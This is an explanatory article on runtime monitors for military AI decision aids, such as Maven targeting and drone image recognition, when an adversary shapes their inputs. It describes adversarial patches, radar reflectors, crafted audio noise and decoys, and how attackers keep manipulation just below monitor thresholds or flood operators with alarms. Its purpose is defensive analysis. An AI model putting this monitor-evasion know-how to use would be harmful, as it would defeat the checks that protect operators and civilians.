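# Monitoring military AI decision aids when the adversary shapes their inputs

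## Military decision aids and the monitors that watch them

A military decision aid is software that turns sensor or intelligence data into detections, positions, target nominations or recommendations for a human decision-maker. Armed forces use such software to pick out vehicles in drone video, keep aircraft on course and draw up lists of places to strike. Much of the data comes from territory, airwaves or websites that an opponent can reach, and the opponent has good reason to falsify it. A runtime monitor is a separate check that runs while a decision aid is in use and raises an alarm when the aid's inputs, internal state or outputs look untrustworthy. These monitors can catch many accidents, but deliberate manipulation is harder to catch because the opponent can study the monitor as well as the aid.

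### What the aids take in and put out

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support software to the 1970s, when the programs relied heavily on complex decision trees. Developers now mostly train a model on large volumes of data instead of writing out the rules, so the model's competence is roughly limited to the kinds of cases in its training data.

A surveillance aid takes in images, video, radar returns or intercepted signals and puts out detections. Each detection has a label and a location, usually with a confidence score, which is the model's estimate of how likely the label is to be right. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a product from the US data-integration company Palantir that combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Palantir says it can notify an operator when the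 data satisfy a rule the operator has set. There is far more data than analysts could watch. Ukraine's deputy defence minister has said that AI goes through more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month (Chatham House, *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, 2026).

A navigation aid combines satellite signals with readings from accelerometers, gyroscopes and sometimes a camera or altimeter. It outputs a position and a velocity, often with an estimate of their likely error. Hardly anyone looks at the raw signals, so a false position reaches the pilot in the same form as a true one.

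A targeting aid combines detections and positions from the other two aids with intelligence records to produce target nominations, which are proposals to strike a particular object at a particular place. It also inherits the other aids' mistakes. The main US policy on autonomy in weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, does not cover these aids, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. They attribute this gap to a flawed presumption that software leaves human judgment intact if it only advises.

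### One nomination in the Maven Smart System

The best-documented targeting aid is the US military's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Palantir is the main software contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public account. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen considerably. The data include drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents, and Maven puts them on a single map.

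Suppose a drone films a missile launcher under some trees. A computer-vision model finds the shape in the video and draws a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen. The analyst confirms or rejects the label. If the analyst confirms it, they can select the launcher as a target, and a recommendation algorithm then ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit it, based on time to strike, distance and fuel. A commander approves the strike, someone sends the order through the same interface, and sensor feeds show the result.

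Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a somewhat more advanced system that gives the analyst a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby. When the target in their example prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options using only the forces already on station. The one weapon available has a larger blast radius, so the commander and a military lawyer must weigh the extra risk to civilians against the chance of losing the target. That decision is theirs to make, but it depends on the software's earlier identification of the object, and by this stage they are several steps removed from the original imagery.

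Maven's language-model component is less well documented. CSIS lists three tools that Palantir has described: one for analyzing documents that users upload, one for interactive assistants and one for building functions that call on a language model. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said that language models can absorb thousands of computer-vision detections, find patterns in them over time and help analysts interpret what an adversary intends. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can use the combined system to generate target lists by type and rank them by strategic importance. The system's language model has been Claude, made by the US company Anthropic. CSIS worked from demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents, and its account does not show what Claude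 contributed to any particular strike.

Claude's use in Maven is also ending. After Anthropic refused contract terms allowing "any lawful use" of the model, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, though CSIS could not say which of their models, if any, would run in Maven. A monitor fitted to the inner workings of one model will need refitting when another model replaces it.

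Maven's largest known use came in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says was ten times what was possible before the system existed. Klare cites a White House figure of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Neither figure shows how many targets an algorithm found and how many were already on a planner's list, and Chatham House wrote in late March that the extent of Maven's role remained unclear. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI tools cut some processes from hours or days to seconds and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

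### Distribution shift, and where a monitor can look

Every trained model depends on its inputs resembling the data it was trained on. Distribution shift is a difference between that training data and the data the model now receives. Statisticians write *p*(*x*) for how often each kind of input *x* occurs, so a shift in the inputs means that *p*(*x*) in the field differs from *p*(*x*) in training. Snow, a new camera, or an enemy who repaints his vehicles will cause such a shift. A model may perform well under one shift and fail badly under another, and its builders often cannot predict which shifts it will handle.

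A monitor can look for problems in an aid's inputs, internal state or outputs. It can check inputs before the aid uses them, for instance by testing whether an image resembles the training images or whether a satellite signal has a plausible strength. It can compare the aid's internal state, the numbers a neural network computes between input and answer, with the values that familiar inputs produce. It can also check the outputs for warning signs, such as a very low confidence score, a tank that jumps two kilometres between frames, or a position that contradicts the altimeter. Checking inputs or outputs requires no access to the model's workings, which helps when a contractor keeps them secret.

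The commonest tool for the first two jobs is an out-of-distribution detector, a monitor that scores how unlike the training data an input is. There are many designs. A typical one passes each training image through a neural network and records a list of numbers, called features, that summarises the image. Thousands of such lists form a cloud of points. A new image becomes one more point, and its score is its distance from the middle of the cloud, measured against how widely the cloud spreads in that direction. In symbols, if *z* is the new image's features, *μ* the average of the training features and *Σ* the matrix that describes their spread, the score is

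*s*(*z*) = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*).

With a single feature, the score is easy to calculate by hand. If the training images have an average brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, an image at 105 is half a standard deviation from the average and scores 0.5² = 0.25, while an image at 140 is four standard deviations away and scores 4² = 16. The builder then sets a threshold, often the score that 95% of ordinary images held back from training fall below, and the detector raises an alarm on any image that scores higher. The score measures only how unfamiliar an image is, not who or what made it unfamiliar or whether the aid's answer is wrong.

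A monitor that looks for manipulation can err by missing a manipulated input or by raising an alarm on an unmanipulated one. The detection rate is the share of manipulated inputs that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unmanipulated inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The 95% threshold gives a false-alarm rate of about 5% if unmanipulated images in the field still look like the ones the builder held back. If such a monitor had checked 1,000 unmanipulated nominations on the first day in Iran, it would have raised about 50 false alarms, and people already short of time would have had to deal with them.

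Natural shift fits awkwardly into this scheme. An image of a snow-covered road is an honest input, so an alarm on it counts as false, even if the aid was about to mistake a snowdrift for a truck and the warning was useful. Whether such an alarm is a success can therefore depend on whether the monitor is meant to catch wrong answers or deception.

### Two failures without a deceiver

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes how natural shift affected an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program. Its source is Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior officer for intelligence and surveillance. The program did well when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed the scene at an angle. Its accuracy fell to about 25% when it received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above.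 Simpson was more worried by the program's confidence: "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He could have meant that it gave high confidence on nine answers in ten, or that its average confidence was 90%. Either way, its confidence gave no warning that about three in four of its answers were wrong.

A monitor that relied on low confidence scores would have raised no alarm through most of this. An out-of-distribution detector would have had a better chance, since a new sensor, a new angle and a new number of missiles should move the features well away from those in the training data. This is an inference, as Simpson mentioned no monitor. The operators knew which sensor they had connected and where it was pointing, so they could have made an even simpler check by comparing both with a list of the conditions in the training data. Simpson blamed the people who chose that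 data, not the algorithm.

In the second failure, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026); other counts range from 156 to more than 170. The mission had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). An initial US military inquiry had already found American forces likely responsible, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. By late October, the Pentagon had not published its full investigation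 or announced a date for doing so. Much of the public account therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters, above all at Bloomberg, and from other outlets' summaries of that reporting.

Those accounts agree on the cause. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that the main military database still listed the site as a Guard facility, although walls and separate entrances had since separated the school from the compound and satellite images showed a playground and sports markings. A Chinese digest of US press reports, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), adds that some American analysts had recorded the changes as early as 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database.

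AI's role is less settled. In March, officials told the *New York Times* that the error was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology". Klare relayed this view in May. The September accounts attributed more of the error to software. Bloomberg's sources, as EconoTimes summarises them, said that Maven included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a partisan piece that also relies on Bloomberg, lists "overreliance on AI" among the unpublished report's findings, along with flawed intelligence and out-of-date imagery. The earlier and later versions are compatible. People failed to update a record, the software passed the stale record along, and other people took the site's appearance on the list as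 a sign that someone or something had checked it. None of these accounts reports that a model mistook the school for a barracks in a picture, and none mentions Iranian deception.

Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to 凤凰网, but Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. If that is right, some staff were relying on a runtime monitor that nobody had agreed to provide. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes so that the system can reassess intelligence and flag anomalies. Maven still cannot correct the source databases itself.

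An out-of-distribution detector would probably not have saved the school in Minab. The database entry was out of date, but it described a Revolutionary Guard facility, like many others in the list. Unlike the Air Force program, which failed on strange inputs, the Minab case involved a familiar one, and only a comparison with something outside the database, such as recent imagery, could have exposed the error.

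### What an adversary changes

An adversary trying to deceive a targeting aid would want to reproduce the conditions at Minab, where a false input looked ordinary. Such inputs occasionally arise by accident, but an adversary can create them deliberately, using decoys, false signals or planted reports, and discard any that look odd.

A monitor's record against accidents is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform against an opponent. Natural shift occurs without regard to the monitor's blind spots, but an opponent can look for them. Suppose 100 kinds of change can make an aid fail and its monitor catches 95 of them. If weather, wear and clerical error produce each kind about equally often, the monitor misses one failure in twenty, and its builder can estimate that rate beforehand by testing on a fair sample. But if an opponent finds out which five kinds the monitor misses and can produce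 one of them, he will use it every time, and the detection rate against him will be close to zero even though nobody has tampered with the monitor.

An adversary may also interfere with the evidence that would expose him. At Minab the satellite pictures had been accurate for years, and anyone who compared them with the database could have seen that the two disagreed. An adversary who plants a false record has a strong incentive to make the pictures agree with it. A monitor built for contested conditions therefore needs an independent channel, a second source of evidence that the adversary cannot falsify by the same act as the first.

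## Stating what the adversary can change and what the monitor must promise

An independent channel is useful only if the adversary cannot falsify it. Whether he can depends on his access, resources and knowledge, so a builder should write these down before choosing a monitor. Security researchers call this description a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides it into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The paper concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model give a wrong answer. Other researchers had quickly broken most published defences against them, and Carlini and colleagues blame much of this on poor evaluation. They argue that without a threat model, a claim about a defence is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

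### Access, cost, knowledge and feedback

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), lists six capabilities an attacker might have. The most relevant to a runtime monitor are control over the inputs, control over some of the training data, and query access (the ability to submit inputs and see the answers).

Adversaries differ in how much control they have over inputs. Much academic work assumes that the attacker can edit an image pixel by pixel. An army hiding a truck can repaint it or park a dummy beside it, but it cannot choose the drone's altitude or camera angle. If its hackers get into the network that carries the video, they can edit pixels, but they can also do simpler damage. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model, provided the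 attacker has access. A monitor that checks images cannot also guard the network, so the threat model should state who does. Training data needs guarding too, because an opponent who slipped pictures of decoys into the training set would corrupt both the monitor and the aid, which would learn to treat the decoys as normal.

Cost matters more in war than in a laboratory. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study from the US research organisation RAND, recommends asking whether the enemy wants to interfere with a given military AI system, what an attack could plausibly do to the system's outputs, what the attack would cost the enemy, and what countermeasures would cost the defender.

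Researchers distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about a system, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as a new random choice each day, if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A monitor's design can't be such a secret, because replacing it could take months.

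An opponent at war can rarely submit pictures to the other side's software, but he can watch what happens to his vehicles. If a missile destroys a decoy, he learns that the decoy passed every check between the drone and the commander. If nothing happens, he learns much less, because a drone may never have flown over.

*SAIPAS* (2025), a simulation study of attacks on radar target recognition, gives a short threat model. The attacker wants the recognition model to mistake one class of object for anything else. He knows the model and the radar's specifications but not the angle from which the radar will view the scene. He can place metal reflectors on the ground and on the target, and he has time to work out where to put them. Earlier studies assumed the attacker also knew the angle, so their success rates are for an easier attack. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the general point that success rates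 from different threat models are not directly comparable.

A threat model for an aid that finds missile launchers in drone video might look like this:

| Question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| What does the adversary want? | The other side wastes missiles on decoys while his launchers survive |
| What can he touch? | Anything on the ground, but not the network or the training data |
| What can he afford? | Enough convincing decoys to outnumber the launchers he leaves in view |
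| What does he know? | How the aid and the monitor work, but not which strike sites the other side will inspect |
| What feedback does he get? | He sees which decoys the other side strikes |

### Which attacks RAND found practical

Zhang and colleagues imagined US forces searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted speech. AI searches the data, people review its detections, and the enemy tries to hide the asset. The researchers left out hacking, reasoning that an enemy inside the network could do worse things than fool a classifier, so their enemy has to change something physical.

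Zhang and colleagues first measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model under attack. They trained a small neural network to classify everyday pictures, which it did with 73% accuracy, and then altered the pictures' pixels to fool it. An attacker who knew everything about the network cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data, and had to practise on a substitute network, still cut it to 18%. Secrecy therefore preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues still advise the Pentagon to protect its models and training data, which is sensible, but these results suggest that a monitor that depends on secrecy would be unreliable. They note that the pictures were unusually alike, which may have made the substitute more effective than it would be with more varied pictures.

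The field test used adversarial patches, printed patterns designed to confuse a detector. When the researchers added patches digitally to images, the detection rates of three models fell almost to zero. They then attached printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. At around 100 feet the patches worked to some extent, and the models detected the Jeep as two separate objects. Higher up, the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly and the effect disappeared. The researchers estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances. The models were not ideal for the test because none had a category for Jeeps and two had not been designed for desert scenes.

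They also calculated that a patch that worked 99% of the time would fail on one frame in 100, or once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, which would be often enough for clever software to track the vehicle. But the calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. Neighbouring frames look almost identical, so a patch that fools the model in one will probably fool it in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

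For radar, the team simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that show up as bright spots. Putting one on each vehicle cut the model's score for finding and naming vehicles from 57% to 32%, though reflectors also draw attention to whatever they are meant to hide. Scattering them at random had no effect. After retraining on images with reflectors, the model scored 56%.

The speech test compared a sophisticated attack with crude ones. A speaker-identification system recognised 82% of the clean clips. Carefully computed noise that listeners could not hear reduced this to 70%. Ordinary static reduced it to 56%, and a lower sampling rate, which discards some of the sound data, reduced it to 32%. The crude methods were easier to spot. In a statistical plot of the clips, those with static or a lower sampling rate formed separate clusters, while those with computed noise were much harder to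 distinguish. However, the computed noise did not survive radio transmission. A newer method had succeeded 70–100% of the time over the air, though in quiet laboratories with the microphone next to the speaker.

The study concludes that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, partly because cheaper and simpler methods often work better. This is only modestly reassuring for anyone building a monitor, which has to handle those methods too. The study dates from 2022 and left decoys to future work. *SAIPAS* has since removed one obstacle to attacks, the need to know the radar's viewing angle, but only in simulation.

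### What a manipulation leaves to detect

Patches and reflectors are unlike anything in the training data, so an out-of-distribution detector is well suited to catching them. A reflector one foot wide can produce a radar return equivalent to 500 square metres. Zhang and colleagues point out that simple image processing can find such bright spots without any AI.

Some changes are too slow to stand out. In February 1942 three large German warships escaped from Brest through the English Channel, and German signals units helped them by slowly increasing the jamming of British coastal radars. Anyone who compared each reading only with the one before would have noticed little. The ships went undetected for more than twelve hours, although bad weather and failed radars on British patrol aircraft also helped them. British operators using a radar frequency the Germans had not jammed noticed aircraft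 circling over the Channel, but at first took them for a rescue operation.

To catch a slow change, a monitor must keep track of earlier errors. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) compared monitors that do this with monitors that don't, using a room-sized water-treatment plant. In one experiment, the attacker tries to overflow a tank by making its sensor report too low a level. Suppose a monitor that doesn't track earlier errors predicts the level each second from the previous reading and the known flow, and raises an alarm if the new reading is off by 10 millimetres or more. The attacker can then add 9 millimetres of error every second, or 540 millimetres in a minute, without setting off the alarm.

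A monitor with a memory keeps a running total of the errors. If *r* is the latest error and *δ* a small allowance for ordinary noise, it updates its total *S* each second by the rule

new *S* = max(0, *S* + |*r*| − *δ*).

With an allowance of 1 millimetre and an alarm once the total passes 20, the same attack adds 8 to the total each second and triggers the alarm in the third second. To stay hidden for a minute, the attacker must keep his total error to 60 × 1 + 20 = 80 millimetres. The real tank overflowed at 300 millimetres above its high-water mark. On that tank, a monitor with a memory prevented undetected attacks from spilling water while raising a false alarm about every 170 minutes, an estimate based on only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal running. The monitor without a memory could prevent spills only by raising many more false alarms. A monitor that keeps re-estimating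 normal behaviour from recent data would lose much of this advantage, because the attack would gradually shift the estimate.

An adversary can also use harmless but unusual objects to trigger alarms. A strangely painted shed is unusual, so an alarm on it is statistically correct, but an operator still has to check it. Zhang and colleagues warn that large numbers of decoys could overwhelm the people who review detections, until commanders are forced to ignore the AI system. Objects that trigger only the monitor could have the same effect, and how easily they do so depends on the monitor's alarm threshold. Because these objects count as manipulated inputs, they could also raise the monitor's measured detection rate while wasting its operators' time. A sudden cluster of alarms from one area may be more informative than any single alarm in it.

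The more closely a decoy matches real inputs, the less there is to detect. The ADM-160, for example, is a small missile that imitates an aircraft on radar. If the imitation is good enough, the radar return contains nothing unusual for a monitor to find. *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) reports wreckage that is the clearest evidence yet of American forces using these decoys over Iran.

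### One hundred launcher images

Suppose an aid has labelled 100 images as missile launchers, and 95 of them show real ones. The enemy then begins using decoys. The next 100 images the aid labels as launchers look like the first 100, but only 40 show real ones. If commanders fire one missile at each target, they waste 5 missiles on the first set and 60 on the second.

An out-of-distribution detector set to a 5% false-alarm rate will raise about five alarms on each set, because *p*(*x*), the frequency of each kind of image, has stayed the same. But *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability that an image *x* shows a real launcher *y*, has fallen from 0.95 to 0.40. A change in *p*(*x*) is usually called virtual drift, and a change in *p*(*y*|*x*) is called real drift, according to the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023).

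A better detector would not help because, as *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains, any score that a monitor computes from the inputs alone is a fixed function of those inputs. If the same images arrive as often as before, the same scores will occur as often as before, whatever is on the ground. This applies to the aid's own confidence score and to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way of comparing two sets of measurements, which *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024) recommends for detecting distribution shift in cybersecurity data.

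The example leaves out one clue, the total number of detections. If the enemy kept all 95 real launchers in view and added decoys until only 40% of the images were genuine, the total would rise from 100 to about 238. A monitor that counted detections could flag the increase even if every image looked normal. To keep the total at 100, the enemy must take 55 real launchers out of view as the decoys appear. That is possible, but it makes the campaign harder, and hidden launchers may be less useful to the enemy.

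Analyzing the images cannot reveal how many of the aid's nominations are still genuine, so someone has to find out what some of the images really showed. Suppose the aid nominates 20 launchers a day and commanders strike them all. Each day a second sensor inspects five of the strike sites, chosen at random, and establishes whether each launcher was real. After every ten inspections, the monitor raises an alarm if six or fewer were real. The alarm would go off in about one batch in 1,000 if 95% of nominations were still genuine, and in about 94.5% of batches if only 40% were.

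### A promise that can fail a test

The claim that a monitor "detects adversarial inputs" is weak because whoever makes it can explain away any failure by saying that the input was not the kind they meant. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete claim that a test could prove false: a classifier is 90% accurate against an attacker who knows everything about the system and may change each pixel by at most 0.031.

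A monitor's detection rate means little unless we know which class of manipulation it covers. In their first trials, Urbina and colleagues launched several attacks on the water plant, and the monitor with a memory detected them all. They then considered an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who keeps every change just below the alarm level. The detection rate against this attacker is zero by definition. They propose instead measuring how far such an attacker can push the system per unit of time without raising an alarm, and comparing that with the average time between false alarms.

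The monitor's promise should include time to alarm because damage builds up until the alarm is raised. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) assigns an expected damage to each moment of an undetected attack and adds it up over the attack's duration. A delay that is harmless in one system might make the alarm useless in another.

The launcher monitor can now make a promise with all of these parts. It covers decoys that the drone's camera cannot tell from launchers, when they make up at least 60% of nominations. It assumes that the enemy can neither fool the second sensor nor predict which sites it will inspect. Under those conditions:

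- The monitor will raise an alarm within four days of the campaign's start with a probability of at least 94%. Each batch takes two days, and a campaign that begins just after a batch has started may go unnoticed until the next one is complete.
- With no campaign under way, it will raise a false alarm about once every five years.
- If the alarm comes on the fourth day, commanders will by then have made about 80 strikes, some 48 of them on decoys.

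An exercise with dummy launchers could prove any of these figures wrong. An enemy who knows what the monitor promises can also use it to decide how many decoys to use. If he limits decoys to 30% of nominations, the chance of an alarm falls to about 35% per batch, and he can continue for longer. But the other side then wastes only six missiles a day instead of twelve.

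## What statistics allows any monitor to promise

The launcher monitor's guarantee was possible because a second sensor inspected some of the strike sites. Many monitors have access only to the aid's own inputs. However they are designed, there is a statistical limit on how well they can detect manipulation, which depends on how much manipulated inputs differ from unmanipulated ones.

### The distance between honest and manipulated data

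Let *P*(*x*) be the share of honest inputs that are of kind *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the share of manipulated inputs that are. The total variation distance between the two is half the sum of their differences, as Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, write it:

*TV* = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|.

The total variation distance, *TV*, between the distributions of honest and manipulated inputs runs from 0, when the two are identical, to 1, when no input could belong to both. It equals the largest difference, over all sets of inputs, between the share of manipulated inputs that fall in the set and the share of honest inputs that do.

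Every monitor defines such a set, namely the inputs on which it raises an alarm. For that set, the difference is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Therefore

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ *TV*.

If the distance is 0.1 and the builder accepts false alarms on 1% of honest inputs, the detection rate cannot exceed 11%.

Some monitors come close to this ceiling. Suppose 90% of the pictures of an enemy's dummy launchers could equally well be pictures of real launchers, while the other 10% show a seam that no real launcher has. The distance is then 0.1. A monitor that raises an alarm on every picture with a seam, and on a random 1% of all other pictures, has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 10.9%.

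Other monitors fall far short of it. Suppose the dummies have no seams, but the enemy parks them in slightly different places:

| Where the launcher stands | Real launchers | Dummies |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | 60% | 55% |
| Under trees | 30% | 25% |
| Under a net | 10% | 20% |

The distance is again ½ × (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10) = 0.1. A net is the best available sign of a dummy, but a monitor that raised an alarm on every net would have a false-alarm rate of 10%. To keep that rate at 1%, it can raise an alarm on only one net in ten, and it then catches 2% of the dummies.

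The bound applies equally to software and to a human analyst looking at the same pictures. A better algorithm can only bring a monitor closer to the bound. Raising the bound requires more data about each input, such as an infrared picture of the same launcher. The kind *x* then describes a pair of pictures, and the distance between honest and manipulated pairs is at least as large as the distance between honest and manipulated ordinary pictures alone.

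### Looking more than once

An enemy who uses many dummies gives the monitor many chances to detect one. In the seam example, a picture of a dummy shows no seam with probability 0.9, so the probability that *n* pictures of different dummies all show no seam is 0.9ⁿ. This probability is 12% after 20 pictures and just under 1% after 44, and the monitor raises no false alarms.

A textbook result, Stein's lemma, covers the general case. If the false-alarm rate stays fixed and the looks are independent, the best monitor's chance of missing the manipulation falls roughly as exp(−*nD*), where

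*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

is the relative entropy between honest and manipulated data. For the seams *D* is 0.105, and exp(−0.105*n*) is the same as 0.9ⁿ. For the nets *D* is only 0.038, so evidence builds up more slowly. A monitor that counts nets in batches of 100 pictures, and raises an alarm at 18 or more, has a false-alarm rate of 1% and misses 27% of all-dummy batches. In batches of 200, with the alarm at 31, it misses about 4%. The formula would have predicted a miss rate of about 2% for batches of 100. It describes the long run, and in small batches the price of keeping false alarms rare is still high.

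These figures also hold only if every picture in the batch shows a dummy. If only one picture in ten shows one, seams appear in 1% of pictures instead of 10%, and the monitor needs 459 pictures instead of 44 to bring its misses below 1%.

Repetition can only amplify a difference that already exists. With *n* independent looks, the total variation distance is at most *n* times the distance for one look, so if the distance for one picture is 0.001, a hundred pictures allow a detection rate at most ten percentage points above the false-alarm rate. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning in reverse to show that if a test on *m* inputs can tell two sources apart, some test on a single input must have an advantage of order 1/*m*. If the imitation is perfect, the distance and *D* are both 0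 and exp(−*nD*) stays at 1 however large *n* becomes, so a thousand pictures of perfect dummies contain no more evidence of deception than one.

The looks must also be independent, and successive frames of one dummy aren't, because a seam on the far side won't appear in any of them. An enemy with his own drone can photograph his dummies first and repair any with visible seams.

### Why no monitor suits every shift

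So far we have assumed that the builder knows *Q* and can choose the best monitor for it, but the enemy usually chooses *Q* after the builder has chosen the monitor.

Suppose honest images come in 1,000 equally common kinds, and a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate flags 50 of them. The enemy finds one kind that the aid mislabels and sends nothing else. His images are very far from honest data, at a distance of 0.999, so near-perfect detection is possible in principle. But a monitor that judges each image separately catches him only if his kind is among the 50. Averaged over the 1,000 kinds he might have picked, its detection rate is 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate, whichever 50 kinds it flags.

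*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) points out that an adversary who finds one error can repeat it, and that this defeats any classifier that has to answer every input. The repetition would be obvious to anyone who looked at the whole batch, and the paper's own defence relies on this.

A monitor's builder has only a finite sample from which to guess which unfamiliar inputs are genuine, so raising an alarm on everything absent from the training data does not solve the problem of detecting manipulation. Any guarantee about the monitor therefore has to specify which manipulations it covers.

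### Detecting small changes is nearly as hard as resisting them

Much research on adversarial examples considers only guarantees against small changes. Two images are within distance *e* of each other if no pixel differs by more than *e* brightness steps. A detector is robust at distance *e* on an image if it labels the original correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within that distance. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that building such a detector is not much easier than building a robust classifier, which must give the correct label every time. Anyone with a detector robust at distance *e* can construct a classifier robust at distance *e*/2.

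Suppose the detector is robust at 8 steps and an attacker has altered a picture of a truck by up to 4. The new classifier first runs the detector on the altered picture and uses its label if it gives one. If the detector rejects the picture, the classifier searches all pictures within 4 steps of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that picture's label. The search always succeeds, because the original picture is within 4 steps and the detector accepts it. The picture it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 steps from the original, and the detector never gives a wrong label within 8 steps, so the classifier answers "truck".

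This search would take impossibly long for a neural network, so nobody can use the classifier in practice. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. A strong claim for a detector therefore deserves as much suspicion as an equally strong claim for a classifier at half the distance.

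Tramèr illustrates this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8 steps out of 255 would imply a classifier with 90% at 4 steps, but the best classifier at the time reached about 79%. Of 14 published detectors Tramèr checked, 12 implied classifiers far better than any then known, and none of the papers had mentioned such a breakthrough. Later tests broke many of these detectors completely. Goldwasser and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner had already, in 2017, defeated all ten detectors they studied with attacks adapted to them.

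A buyer can apply the same check to a contractor's claim by halving the claimed distance and asking whether any existing classifier is robust at that distance. The check works with any measure of distance, but there is no obvious way to measure how far a plywood launcher is from a steel one, so claims about decoys are harder to test this way.

### A task where mitigation works and detection cannot

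A defender may not need to detect a manipulation if he can mitigate it, meaning give a good answer despite it. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares the two approaches. In its set-up, a trainer publishes a model, an attacker studies it and sends a batch of inputs, and a defender responds. With detection, the defender can only flag the batch or accept the model's answers, while mitigation also lets him substitute his own. Either defence must rarely flag honest batches and rarely let through a batch with many wrong answers.

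For classification, anyone who can detect manipulation can also mitigate it, and vice versa. A detector becomes a mitigator if it flags the same batches and otherwise repeats the model's answers. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender compares its answers with the model's and flags the batch if they often differ. Each input has only one right label, so at least one of the two is wrong wherever they disagree. The mitigator is seldom wrong on batches it does not flag, so frequent disagreement on those batches means the model is often wrong. Unlike Tramèr's construction, this one is fast and does not limit the size of the manipulation.

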